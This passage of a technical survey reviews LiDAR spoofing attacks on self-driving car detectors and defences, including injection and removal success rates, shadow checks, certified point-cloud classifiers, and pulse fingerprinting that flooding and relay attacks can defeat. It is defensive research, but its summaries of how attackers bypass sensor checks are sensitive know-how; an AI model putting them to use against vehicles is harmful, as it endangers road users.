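| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
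| LoGoNet (also uses cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Injection succeeded in 32 to 54 per cent of cases, and removal across 20 degrees succeeded in 94 to 100 per cent. The removal result is expected, because at that width the simulation deletes every point in the sector, leaving almost nothing for a detector that uses one LiDAR scan. At 60 degrees, a tenth of the points remain and the detectors differ more. The removal rates count only scans in which the simulated laser fired, whereas the real laser sometimes fails to fire when it should.

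Zhang and colleagues counted a box as a detection only if it overlapped the true position by at least 70 per cent. This rule makes removal look more successful than it is, since a slightly misplaced box counts as a miss, and injection look less successful, since a car may brake just as hard for a misplaced phantom. For most detectors, at least a fifth of the phantoms had confidence scores above 0.7 out of 1, so ignoring low-confidence detections would not solve the problem.

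The injected cars barely changed the standard benchmark score, so a developer who watched only this score would have seen no sign of the problem. In the hardest setting, the score fell by at most 2.2 points. Half the injected cars fooled PTT, yet its score did not fall at all.

Detectors with better clean accuracy tended to resist removal attacks better but injection attacks worse. In 2020, Sun and colleagues had already found that phantoms fooled PointPillars and PointRCNN more often as the two detectors improved during training. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations. A detector that uses earlier scans might carry false points forward and compound the error. The cause might also be a common training method. To give detectors more examples, developers copy cars from one scan into others, often without removing the points that the pasted cars should hide. The result looks much like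 an injection attack, but the training data labels the pasted car as real, so training rewards the detector for accepting the kind of physically impossible car that CARLO rejects.

To separate the explanations, Zhang and colleagues gave PHiM a memory module that compares each part of a scan with what it predicts there. The success rate of removal fell slightly, from 87 to 82 per cent at 60 degrees in a smaller experiment, but injection became more successful in five of six settings. They favour the pasted cars as the explanation. They think accumulated errors are an unlikely cause because the module filters the points before detection and the attack was confined to a single scan. Their evidence is indirect, as they did not run the more direct test of retraining a detector without pasted cars.

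The table also suggests that the number of scans a detector uses matters more than its clean accuracy. Every multi-scan detector was easier to fool with injection than every single-scan detector, but better at resisting removal at 60 degrees. DSVT uses one scan and is almost as accurate as the best multi-scan detector, yet its injection rate is among the lower ones. Injection may work better on multi-scan detectors because a phantom at a fixed place gathers points from scan to scan, as a parked car does. Nine detectors are too few to settle the question, particularly as MSF and PTT both build on CenterPoint-4f.

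Even the detectors with memory relied mainly on the latest scan. When a removal attack on CenterPoint-4f began, its success rate rose from 0 to about 47 per cent with the first attacked scan and reached about 90 per cent once all four scans were affected. It fell to about 15 per cent with the first clean scan, although the other three were still corrupted. This reliance on the latest scan helps a car recover quickly, but it also means that the memory provides little check on new data.

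All these attacks took place in software, and Zhang and colleagues leave tests with real lasers to future work.

### Different attacks, different winners

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared two recent detectors with two older ones under five digital attacks and found the recent ones just as vulnerable. The results depended heavily on the kind of attack. On the nuScenes dataset, adding points cut PointPillars' accuracy for cars by 85 per cent, while shifting existing points cut it by only 10 per cent. For CenterPoint, the drops were 4 and 66 per cent respectively. Chandorkar and colleagues attribute the difference to how the detectors divide space. PointPillars groups points into vertical columns, which makes it less sensitive to small shifts but very sensitive to extra points. CenterPoint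 groups them into small boxes, called voxels, and depends more on their exact positions.

Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) found the opposite using *LiDAR-SHIELD*, a software framework for testing LiDAR models. When they shifted points in KITTI scans by up to 10 centimetres, PointPillars lost 89 per cent of its accuracy, while the voxel-based detector SECOND lost 35 per cent. The two studies' results also differ for LiDAttack, an attack that needs only the detector's outputs. It had almost no effect in the first study but cut SECOND's accuracy by a quarter in the second.

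The studies used different data and different versions of the attacks, so both may be right. But a manufacturer that chose PointPillars because it resisted shifted points better in one study would have chosen the weaker detector according to the other. Most of these attacks also require access to the detector's neural network and move points across the scan more freely than a spoofing laser can. Tests with them show how fragile a detector is, but not much about how often a roadside attack would work. Chandorkar and colleagues recommend training on attacked data but did not test whether it helps.

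### Adaptive attacks

An attacker who knows about a defence can design an attack to get around it. Defences should be tested against such adaptive attacks, because anyone can buy a car with the defence and study it for months. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

Sun and colleagues also tried to defeat CARLO. An attacker with few points can do little about the empty space inside a detected box, but might get the detector to draw a smaller box, which would contain less of it. They searched for phantoms that would both fool Apollo's detector and shrink the box, and CARLO withstood them. However, the search could only rotate the whole pattern around the sensor and move it nearer or farther, which, as they note, hardly changes the size of the box. A search that rearranged individual points would have been a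 harder test, and they acknowledge that others may find stronger attacks.

A check can also give the attacker a new target. If a car dismisses objects with abnormal shadows, an attacker can make it dismiss a real pedestrian by injecting points into the shadow behind them, without altering the pedestrian's own points. Hau and colleagues foresaw this and trained a second classifier to tell a phantom's shadow from a real shadow with added points, which it did correctly 96 per cent of the time. An error could make the car ignore a person it had already detected.

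Researchers can test only part of the attack set, so failed attacks cannot prove a defence complete. A single successful attack proves it incomplete, and the reported successes already do so for CARLO. At a success rate of 5.5 per cent per attempt, and if attempts are independent, an attacker who targets 13 passing cars has a better than even chance of getting at least one phantom past the check.

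### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that few attackers are experts and that a defence can make a car safer without stopping every attack. CARLO may raise the number of points needed for a phantom car from 60 to around 1,500. Shadow-Catcher also requires the phantom to have a convincing shadow, and 3D-TC2 requires a convincing history in earlier frames. Each check takes little computation, and a phantom that has to pass all three is harder to build than one that has to pass only one. Better sensors make phantoms harder still to build, because a LiDAR with twice as many laser channels records about twice as many points on the same car, and the attacker has to imitate all of them.

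This is a good reason to install the checks, but attackers' equipment improves too. CARLO's designers assumed at most 200 false points, and four years later Jin and colleagues injected more than 16,000 with radio waves. The checks also hinder almost no attacks except injection. None of the three makes it harder to erase a pedestrian from the scan, so an attacker who wants a collision can do that instead. The check designed to find hidden objects raised false alarms in most ordinary scenes when You, Xu and Demetriou rebuilt it.

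The checks may be more useful after an attack. Hau and colleagues suggest running Shadow-Catcher on recorded scans, where it doesn't have to work in real time and a false alarm wastes an investigator's time instead of causing an emergency stop. Evidence that a car braked for an object with an impossible shadow could help the police look for a laser, and the risk of getting caught may deter some attackers.

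## Mathematical guarantees for point clouds

A certificate covers every attack up to a stated size, unlike the test results behind an empirical defence. Researchers have certified point-cloud models since 2021, but nearly always models that classify a single object from its points, which is a simpler task than a car's. The usual test set is ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 computer-drawn objects in 40 classes, such as tables and aeroplanes.

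Zhang, Jia and colleagues report in *PointCert* that adding or modifying a single point out of 10,000 can substantially reduce the accuracy of an undefended point cloud classifier.

### Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Randomized smoothing, a method from image recognition, can give any classifier a certificate. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the input barely alters the noisy copies as a group, so it can change only a small share of the labels.

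Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give the standard theorem. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Suppose the winning label gets at least a share p₁ of the votes and no other label gets more than p₂. Then no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. With σ at 0.5 and votes split 99 per cent to 1, R is 1.16. In practice the program estimates the shares from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

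Liu, Jia and Gong explain in *PointGuard* that this method works poorly for point clouds because it needs an input of fixed length. It can cover points that an attacker moves, but not points they add or delete.

Randomised smoothing also gives weak guarantees against a few large changes, which are what a spoofing laser produces. The ModelNet40 objects in the tests lie in a cube that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction, so an attacker can move one point by up to 3.46, the length of the diagonal. Even if all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, with σ at 0.5 as in the comparison, the certified radius R is only about 1.6 at 99.99 per cent confidence. That is too small to certify an object when even one point can move anywhere in the cube. More noise would increase R but also blur the object.

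PointGuard, published in 2021, leaves out points instead of adding noise. It draws 16 points at random from a cloud of 2,048, classifies them, repeats this 10,000 times and takes a majority vote. If an attacker modifies 30 of the points, about 79 per cent of the possible samples contain none of them. In the worst case, the other 21 per cent all switch their votes from the winner to the runner-up, so the label stays the same if the winner leads by more than 42 percentage points.

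PointGuard correctly labelled 69.7 per cent of the ModelNet40 test objects with a guarantee that modifying up to 30 points would not change the label. Randomized smoothing scored 0 in the same test. PointNet without a defence also scored 0, but under an actual attack. PointNet is a widely used network that calculates a set of features for each point separately and keeps the highest value of each feature across the cloud.

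When an attacker deletes points, the guaranteed accuracy is close to the measured accuracy of an empirical defence. With 100 points deleted, a filter called DUP-Net reached 67.7 per cent accuracy against one known attack, while PointGuard guaranteed 64.3 per cent against any attack.

The guarantee still depends on chance, because PointGuard estimates the vote from random samples. Liu and colleagues capped the probability of a wrong certificate at 1 in 10,000. At that limit, a car that certified 20 objects in each of ten scans a second could produce one wrong certificate every 50 seconds. A wrong certificate would do harm only if someone attacked that object at that moment in a way the certificate had wrongly excluded, so harm would be rarer than wrong certificates. Drawing and classifying 10,000 samples for each object may be the greater obstacle in a moving car.

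### PointCert's majority vote

PointCert, published in 2023, removes the element of chance. It works in four steps:

1. It writes each point's coordinates as a string of text and applies a hash function, which converts the text into a large number. The number looks random, but the same text always gives the same number.
2. It divides this number by m, the chosen number of groups, and uses the remainder to assign the point to a group. Each point belongs to exactly one group.
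3. A classifier labels each group separately. Empty groups do not vote.
4. The label with the most votes wins. The labels have numbers, and in a tie the label with the smaller number wins.

In the main experiments, m was 400 and each cloud had 10,000 points, so groups averaged 25 points. The hash uses coordinates because the points in a cloud have no fixed order. If it used a point's place in a list, one extra point at the top could move all the others to new groups.

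Let k be the largest number of groups that one change can affect. An added or deleted point affects one group, so k is 1. A modified point can leave one group and enter another, so k is 2. An attacker who changes t points therefore affects at most kt groups.

Write M(y) for the votes of the winning label y and M(l) for those of another label l. In the worst case, every affected group switches from y to l. Then y has M(y) − kt votes and l has M(l) + kt. The original label still wins if

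M(y) − kt ≥ M(l) + kt + I(y > l).

The tie-break term I(y > l) is 1 if y has a larger number than l, because y then loses ties and needs one more vote. Otherwise it is 0. Solving for t, and allowing for every rival label, gives the certified size:

t = ⌊(M(y) − max[M(l) + I(y > l)]) / 2k⌋.

The maximum is over all labels l other than y, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number.

Suppose 300 groups vote "car", 60 vote "van", 40 are split among other labels, and the tie-break term is 0. With this lead of 240 votes, PointCert certifies "car" against up to 240/2 = 120 added points or 240/4 = 60 modified points. After 120 additions, the vote could be tied at 180 each, but "car" would still win because its label has the smaller number. If the tie-break term were 1, the limit for added points would be 119.

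The PointCert paper also proves that this formula is the best possible without assumptions about the classifier, because for any larger t the guarantee fails for some classifier and some attack. A real attacker might need many more points, since each one would have to land in the right group and change that group's label. A laser that places points to within a few centimetres gives the attacker little control over the group, which depends on a hash of each point's exact coordinates.

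### What a larger certificate would take

Suppose an attacker can add 4,200 points. By Jin and colleagues' count, that is more than the best laser attack on the VLP-16 can add, but only about a quarter of the number they injected by radio. PointCert can certify a label against 4,200 added points only if the label leads by at least 8,400 votes, which requires at least 8,400 non-empty groups to vote for it.

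In a cloud of 10,000 points, that leaves about one point per group. Hashing leaves many groups empty, so m would have to be about 28,000 to produce 8,400 non-empty groups. The classifier would then have to recognise a car from one point, or occasionally two or three, and almost never make a mistake.

No classifier can raise the certificate above n/(2k) points, because a cloud of n points fills at most n groups and the lead therefore can't exceed n votes. On a LiDAR, a false point usually replaces the real one in the same direction, which counts as a modification, so k is 2 and the limit is n/4 points.

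| Cloud | Points | Most added points PointCert could certify | Most replaced points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 object | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Car a few metres ahead | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Road patch 2 m square, 5–10 m ahead, KITTI's sensor | 860 | 430 | 215 |
| Adult 40 m ahead, VLP-16 | About 10 | 5 | 2 |

These limits assume that every group contains one point and votes correctly, so real certificates would be much smaller.

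Other methods might do somewhat better, but none can tell apart two objects whose point clouds an attacker has made identical. If a car and a van have 2,000 points each, the attacker can produce the same cloud from either one by adding the other's 2,000 points, or by replacing 1,000 of its points with 1,000 of the other's.

A denser LiDAR raises these limits in proportion to the number of points, but it doesn't necessarily make an undefended detector harder to fool. Chandorkar and colleagues found that density and robustness were largely unrelated, and that the Waymo dataset's 64-beam scans did not protect detectors from attacks that shifted points.

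### PointCert's results

On ModelNet40, PointCert gave a correct and certified label to 79 per cent of objects when an attacker could change any 50 of the 10,000 points. Randomized smoothing and PointGuard both scored 0 per cent.

PointGuard's score of 0 depends on the settings. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted the older methods until all three had similar certified accuracy without an attack, which meant giving PointGuard samples of 256 points instead of 16. With 50 altered points in the cloud, about 73 per cent of the larger samples contain at least one, and PointGuard can certify nothing once that share reaches half. With samples of 16, the share would be about 8 per cent, and PointGuard would very likely have certified many of the objects. The scores of 79 and 0 therefore exaggerate PointCert's advantage, though it is real, because PointCert's guarantee is certain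 and its groups don't overlap.

A smaller m puts more points in each group, so the classifier names objects more accurately, but one false point then affects a larger share of the votes. The classifier also has to be trained on groups instead of whole objects. One trained on whole objects did worse, though a second network that filled in each group's missing points recovered part of the lost accuracy.

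PointCert took up to 0.51 seconds per object. In that time, a LiDAR running at ten scans a second produces about five scans, each with many objects. Faster hardware could make PointCert fast enough, but 21 per cent of objects would still have no correct, certified label when 50 points are changed.

### Rotation, deformation and small shifts

Other certificates cover changes to a whole object. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DCertify, which can prove that a network recognises an object at every rotation within a given range.

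As an object turns, each point follows a curve. 3DCertify encloses this curve between two straight-line limits, using a linear approximation and a bound on its error. It then calculates limits on the network's output layer by layer. If the correct label scores highest everywhere within the final limits, the network is certain to classify the object correctly throughout the rotation. The limits always contain the true values but are often wider than necessary, so the program may fail to certify a robust network.

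Lorenz and colleagues' program certified 95.7 per cent of correctly classified objects, each with only 64 points, against rotations of up to 60 degrees either way around the vertical axis. It split the range into 2-degree steps and proved each step separately. With 1,024 points and no splitting, it certified only 37.1 per cent for rotations of up to 3 degrees. PointNet keeps the highest value of each feature across the points, and this step is hard to bound when there are many points, though Lorenz and colleagues bounded it better than earlier verifiers did. They also left out a part of PointNet that realigns the object before classification. Mu and Ruan (2022) later included it in *3DVerifier*.

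3DCertify can also certify classifications against small, independent shifts of every point, up to about 1 per cent of the object's size. For a car, that is a few centimetres, comparable to a LiDAR's ordinary measurement error. A normally trained network received no certificates of this kind. With training designed to make proofs easier, 91.4 per cent of correctly classified 64-point objects received one, but ordinary accuracy fell from 85.7 to 77.6 per cent.

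In *3DeformRS* (2022), Pérez, Pérez and colleagues returned to randomized smoothing but applied the noise to the angle of rotation. Their method rotates the object by many random angles, classifies each copy and chooses the most common label. If the angles are drawn uniformly from −λ to λ, that label is guaranteed for any rotation up to λ(p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two labels. If λ is 90 degrees and those shares are 90 and 5 per cent, the guarantee covers rotations up to 76.5 degrees. The same approach works for shearing, twisting and tapering. *TPC* (2022), another smoothing method, also covers these deformations.

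For PointNet with 1,024 points and a rotation of 3 degrees, 3DeformRS gave a certificate three times as large as 3DCertify's in a twentieth of the time, but with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

Certified rotations were also smaller on scans of real objects. The average for PointNet++, a successor to PointNet, fell from 83 degrees on ModelNet40 to 22 degrees on ScanObjectNN, a collection of such scans. The average for a third network, DGCNN, fell from 74 to 18 degrees. Like LiDAR scans, scans of real objects have gaps where one part of an object hides another.

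The latest certificate for point clouds appears to be FreqCert, from November 2025. In *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025) link each point to its nearest neighbours and use the resulting network to separate the object's broad shape from its fine detail. They draw 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, each emphasising a different level of detail, and take a majority vote of the groups' classifications. They report certificates for total shifts of up to 0.12, compared with 0.02 for randomized smoothing. If the objects fit in a sphere of radius 1, as is usual, 0.12 is about 27 centimetres for a car 4.5 metres long, and this limit applies to the shifts of all points combined.

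The published proof does not establish this result. One step relies on 2x + x² being smaller than x/2 for small positive x, but 2x + x² is always larger. At most, the argument would show that each point stays in its group, but the points would still have moved, and the classifier might give them a different label. FreqCert resisted known attacks well, with accuracy above 70 per cent at a total shift of 1.0, but for now it is only an empirical defence.

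Certificates of this kind would do little against spoofing, even with a sound proof. A guarantee against rotation is useful in ordinary driving because a van may stand at any angle to the road, but a laser attack scatters or replaces some of the van's points without moving the van.

### From a single object to a road

Each ModelNet40 point cloud contains a single object, whereas a LiDAR scan mixes an object's points with those of the road, buildings and other traffic. If PointCert divided a whole VLP-16 scan of about 28,900 points into 400 groups, a pedestrian 40 metres away, with about 10 points, would appear in at most 10 of them. At least 390 groups would contain none of the pedestrian's points, and their votes would outnumber the rest.

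Cutting out the pedestrian's points first would avoid this problem, but the program that finds them would need its own guarantee. A car could instead divide the road ahead into fixed patches and certify each as clear or occupied. Small groups suit this task better, because even a single point's height may show whether it lies on the road surface. A simple majority vote would still miss any obstacle that accounts for less than half of a patch's points. Even under ideal conditions, the patch in the table could withstand at most 215 replaced points. That is only slightly more than the 200 that Sun and colleagues assumed in 2020, and later attacks far exceed it.

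Detection can also fail in more ways than classification. A detector can output any number of boxes, so a proof has to rule out missing boxes, extra boxes and boxes in the wrong place.

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) come closest to a certificate for driving. They tested detectors in the CARLA driving simulator, in scenes with a single car ahead that an attacker could turn or move along the road. They focused mainly on systems that combine cameras and LiDAR, but also certified SECOND, which uses LiDAR alone.

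With the car ahead turned by up to 20 degrees, the researchers could guarantee in all 62 test scenes that SECOND's best box would overlap the true one by at least half. At 25 degrees, they could not guarantee this in any scene. Even at 10 degrees, they could not guarantee in any scene that the detector's confidence would reach 0.8, their threshold for reporting a vehicle, so the software might discard a correctly placed box. When the attacker could vary the car's distance between 10 and 11 metres, they could guarantee neither property in any scene. The guarantees hold with 95 per cent confidence.

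Huang and colleagues did not consider added or removed points. No published certificate appears to protect a LiDAR detector against them in a full driving scene.

### A stable answer can still be wrong

In a laboratory, researchers start with a clean point cloud whose correct label they know, and ask how much an attacker could alter it before the label changes. A self-driving car has to classify scans that someone may already have altered. If PointCert labels an object in such a scan "car" and certifies that label against 120 added or deleted points, an attacker who stayed within that limit did not change the label. The certificate doesn't show whether the label was correct before the attack or whether the attacker stayed within the limit.

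A dense phantom can therefore receive a certificate too. If an attacker injects 2,000 points in the shape of a van, the classifier labels nearly every group "van", and PointCert certifies the phantom as strongly as it would a real van. If a car's software treated large certificates as evidence that objects are real, it would assign high confidence to the phantom and brake for it.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, prove something about the road itself. They analyse Depth Clustering, an algorithm that uses geometry instead of a neural network to separate obstacles from the ground. Under stated conditions, it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

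y ≥ ax + b,

where a and b depend on the LiDAR and the algorithm's settings. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be.

The proof is possible partly because the task is limited. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know only how far away an obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks. An obstacle that seems closer than it is may slow the car down but won't cause it to hit that obstacle. The algorithm processed a cloud of 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a small computer.

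The formula implies a speed limit. If it guaranteed detection of every relevant obstacle within 40 metres, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared could stop in time from 91 kilometres an hour, or from a lower speed once reaction time is included. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a system that uses the formula this way, with a separate safety layer that stops the car if the neural network misses an obstacle.

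The guarantee depends on real echoes reaching the algorithm. In principle, one could extend it to removal attacks by counting points. If a van had to return at least 200 points and an algorithm needed only 20 to detect it, the van would remain detectable after an attacker removed any 180. But Sato and colleagues' adaptive attack removed at least 96 per cent of the points in its window, which would leave at most 8 of the 200. To make such a proof useful, engineers would first have to build a LiDAR that keeps more of its true echoes under attack.

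## Verifying that the returning light is the sensor's own

An ordinary LiDAR accepts any light of the right wavelength that arrives while its receiver is open, without checking where the light came from. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, see this as the root of the spoofing problem. A LiDAR that could authenticate light, by checking that it came from the sensor's own laser, would reject false pulses before they became points. This would remove attacks that rely on forged pulses from the attack set, however many pulses the attacker sent.

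Rejecting false light doesn't recover the true reading. If an attacker's laser floods the LiDAR while a pedestrian stands in the lane, a sensor that detects the false light can report that it has no valid measurement in those directions, but not that someone is there. To detect the pedestrian, it has to separate the true echo from the false pulses. Even the true echo gives only the length of the path the light took, which is not always the distance to an object in the lane.

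The proof about two scenes that give the same reading therefore still applies when the sensor can recognise false light, because a flood of light leaves the same blank whether or not the lane is empty. Authentication does stop an attacker from filling that blank with false points that imitate the road surface, so the car has to slow down only where the sensor reports rejected light. But the sensor must report those rejections separately from ordinary gaps, which driving software tends to treat as empty.

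### Unpredictable timing

Timing randomisation varies the interval between laser shots. *An Adaptive High Frequency Removal Attack to Bypass Pulse Fingerprinting* (Hayakawa, Sato and colleagues) reports variations of up to 1.3 microseconds, equivalent to 195 metres of measured distance. An attacker who fires without seeing the sensor's pulse can't choose where in that range the false point will appear. If all positions are equally likely, about one false point in 390 lands within a given half-metre, and faking a van requires dozens of points in the right places at once.

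An attacker can still scatter hundreds of points at random, and removal attacks, which need no such precision, still work.

The timing stays secret only until the pulse leaves the sensor. An attacker can then relay the pulse, sending the same light back after a delay. The relayed light is identical to the original, so Hayakawa and colleagues consider this attack effective, in theory, against every LiDAR. But the false points always appear farther away than the relay, as in Petit and colleagues' 2015 attack. A relay 60 metres ahead can't create false points 10 metres ahead, but a relay in a nearby car could create them dangerously close.

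### Silent shots

*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) extends PyCRA, a 2015 scheme that detects false signals by switching off a sensor's outgoing signal at random moments. Without an attacker, the receiver should then pick up nothing, so any signal that does arrive must come from another source. The name stands for physical challenge-response authentication, where the challenge is switching off the signal and the correct response is for the receiver to pick up nothing. According to Hu and colleagues, the scheme identified attacks on magnetic sensors and radio-frequency identification tags.

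In August 2016, Shin, Son and colleagues showed in *Sampling Race* that an attacker could bypass PyCRA completely. PyCRA's only secret is when the sensor's signal switches on and off, and a digital receiver needs time to register a change. An attacker who notices that the signal has stopped, and stops transmitting within that time, goes undetected. Shin and colleagues built PyCRA's check into a medical drop counter and defeated it with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. They concluded that no defence against spoofing of active sensors was yet both robust and general.

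In a LiDAR, silent shots could still catch some attackers. A relay sends nothing when it receives nothing, so silent shots don't expose it, but it can't create points closer than itself. To create a closer point, the attacker must fire before the sensor's light arrives, without knowing whether the sensor will fire. If the LiDAR skips one shot in 100 at random, an attacker who places 60 such points in a scan has a 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 per cent, chance of avoiding every silent shot. Over five scans, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Silent shots would expose a continuous flood of pulses even sooner.

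Hu and colleagues object that a LiDAR can't sense its surroundings while it is switched off. This would rule out long pauses, but skipping one shot in 100 removes only about 290 of the VLP-16's 28,900 shots per scan. The bigger drawback is that a skipped shot reveals the attack but not the objects it hides.

### Marking the pulses

Pulse fingerprinting encodes a secret in the light the sensor emits. In the most common design, the LiDAR sends two pulses for each measurement and chooses the interval between them at random. It accepts a returning pair only if the interval matches within a tolerance, to allow for measurement error. In an example from Hayakawa and colleagues, the sensor sends two pulses 400 nanoseconds apart and accepts any pair between 380 and 420 nanoseconds apart.

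Manufacturers don't publish the details, so Hayakawa and colleagues estimated them for commercial sensors. The Hesai XT32 chooses intervals between 250 and 450 nanoseconds and accepts a window of about 42 nanoseconds, so it can tell only about five intervals apart. The Livox Mid-360 has a range of 300 nanoseconds and a window of about 250, so it can barely tell any of its intervals apart. A simple flood of pulses erased objects from the Mid-360's scans but largely failed against the XT32.

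A wide tolerance matters because an attacker gets many chances to match the mark. Suppose that a random pair of false pulses passes the check with probability 0.005. If 100 independent pairs arrive during one measurement, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

A check that rejects 99.5 per cent of false pairs would therefore accept at least one false pair in 39 per cent of measurements. To reduce this to 1 per cent, each false pair would need to have a probability of about 0.0001 of passing. The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of pulses, and fifteen pulses already form 105 pairs. These pairs are not independent, so the formula gives only a rough guide.

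Narrowing the tolerance reduces the chance of a false match but makes the sensor reject more of its own echoes. No practical tolerance solves the problem entirely, because a dense enough flood of pulses contains a match for every interval. Sato and colleagues defeated sensors with fingerprinting this way. Hayakawa and colleagues therefore describe interval-based fingerprinting as a mitigation rather than an ultimate countermeasure, and suggest adding other features of the pulse, such as its strength and width.

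### The price of a longer mark

A manufacturer could make the mark harder to match by sending more pulses, but Sato and colleagues explain that this is difficult because the invisible laser light can injure people's eyes. Doubling the number of pulses at the same strength doubles the laser's average power. If the sensor instead divides its permitted power among more pulses, each pulse is weaker and the LiDAR can't detect objects as far away.

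Because an echo's power falls with the square of the distance, a pulse with half the power reaches 71 per cent (1/√2) as far. The table assumes five distinguishable intervals between neighbouring pulses, as on the XT32, and a fixed total power. It also assumes that the sensor must detect each pulse separately.

| Pulses per measurement | Possible marks | Range compared with one pulse |
|---|---|---|
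| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 71% |
| 3 | 25 | 58% |
| 4 | 125 | 50% |
| 5 | 625 | 45% |

The range of a 200-metre LiDAR would fall to about 90 metres by the last row. Even 625 marks might not be enough, because a dense flood of pulses contains many combinations of five.

The sensor also cannot outshine the attacker, so it has to recognise its own light by some property other than brightness. *Secure FMCW LiDAR Systems with Frequency Encryption*, by Rezaei, Hussein and Moazeni (2022), gives the usual eye-safety limit for a 1,550-nanometre LiDAR as about 10 milliwatts. An object scatters the sensor's light in all directions, while an attacker can aim a narrow beam at the receiver. Rezaei and colleagues calculate that, with equally powerful lasers 60 metres apart, the false light can arrive about 10 million times as strong as the true echo.

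### Random intervals and random strengths

In October 2026, researchers at Keio University in Japan presented a chip that adds a second secret without adding pulses. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, randomise both the interval between two pulses and the ratio of their strengths. For measurement k, let Δtₖ be the interval the sensor chose and rₖ the ratio. The sensor measures the interval Δt̂ and the ratio r̂ of each returning pair, and accepts the pair only if

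|Δt̂ − Δtₖ| ≤ τ and |r̂ − rₖ| ≤ ε,

where τ and ε are the tolerances for time and strength. If the sensor sends pulses 300 nanoseconds apart with strengths in the ratio 5:3, a false pair 290 nanoseconds apart may satisfy the first condition, but two false pulses of equal strength will probably fail the second.

Hu and colleagues had criticised earlier marks based on brightness because an object's material, size and roughness distort the strength of its reflection. The ratio largely avoids this problem because both pulses follow the same path and hit the same object within a few hundred nanoseconds. A dark coat, for example, weakens both by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 5:3. This works only while the receiver responds in proportion to the light. Very bright light can saturate the receiver and distort the measured ratio.

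The second condition can greatly reduce false matches. If one false pair in ten had the right ratio, independently of its interval, the probability of 0.005 in the earlier example would fall to 0.0005. With 100 pairs, the sensor would then accept a false one in about 5 per cent of measurements instead of 39. The weaker pulse reduces the sensor's range somewhat, because the sensor has to detect both pulses. At a ratio of 5:3, the weaker pulse has 60 per cent of the stronger one's power and reaches 77 per cent as far.

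The prototype varies the strength of its pulses quickly by charging a capacitor for 100 to 1,000 nanoseconds before each one. Measuring the strength of every returning pulse would normally take a lot of power. Light worth measuring arrives less than 1 per cent of the time, so the chip saves power by converting the signal to numbers only around each peak. Its receiving circuits use 3.1 milliwatts per channel, 60 per cent less than an earlier design. The prototype detected bright targets at up to 120 metres and dark ones at up to 50 metres.

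Nonaka and colleagues tested the new check with a pedestrian 40 metres away and a laser flooding the sensor. Without the check, every measurement failed and the pedestrian disappeared from the point cloud. With it, 73 per cent of the measurements were correct and the pedestrian reappeared.

The researchers ran this check on recorded data, not on the chip. They scanned the scene twice under attack, with the laser at two different drive voltages, and compared the signal strengths afterwards. They have not yet shown that the chip can send and authenticate a random pair within a single shot. They tested only indoors and only against the original flooding attack, not the adaptive version that defeats interval-based fingerprinting. They assume the attacker knows the design and can send pulses of any timing and strength, but cannot predict the random choices. A relay doesn't need to predict them,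 and Nonaka and colleagues say that stopping one would require a further defence.

A guarantee requires a minimum that holds for every attack in the set, but the 73 per cent figure is a measured average for one attack. If the losses were spread evenly, that average would be enough for many objects. A van that normally returned 200 points would keep about 146, far more than the 20 that the guaranteed algorithm in the earlier example needed.

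### Frequency-modulated LiDAR

An FMCW LiDAR authenticates light to some extent by the way it measures distance. It mixes the returning light with some of the light it is currently sending, whose frequency rises steadily in what engineers call a chirp. Let γ be the rate at which the frequency rises and t the light's travel time. The mixture then contains a beat, a signal at the difference between the two frequencies:

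f = γt.

In the example Rezaei and colleagues simulated, the frequency rises by 10 gigahertz in 100 microseconds. An echo from 60 metres away takes 0.4 microseconds to return, which gives a beat of 40 megahertz.

Light from another laser normally produces no usable beat. Even two lasers from the same production batch can differ in frequency by more than 100 gigahertz, far more than the receiver can measure. Flooding the sensor with ordinary pulses therefore has little effect unless they are strong enough to damage or overwhelm the detector. The scanning beam also points at the attacker for only one measurement per scan, so the attacker has little time to study it.

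Rezaei and colleagues found that these obstacles might not stop an attacker. In their simulation, the attacker learned the victim's chirp over several scans and used it in a later one to make an object 60 metres away appear to be 90 metres away. They used a simulation because no such scanning LiDAR was commercially available to test at the time.

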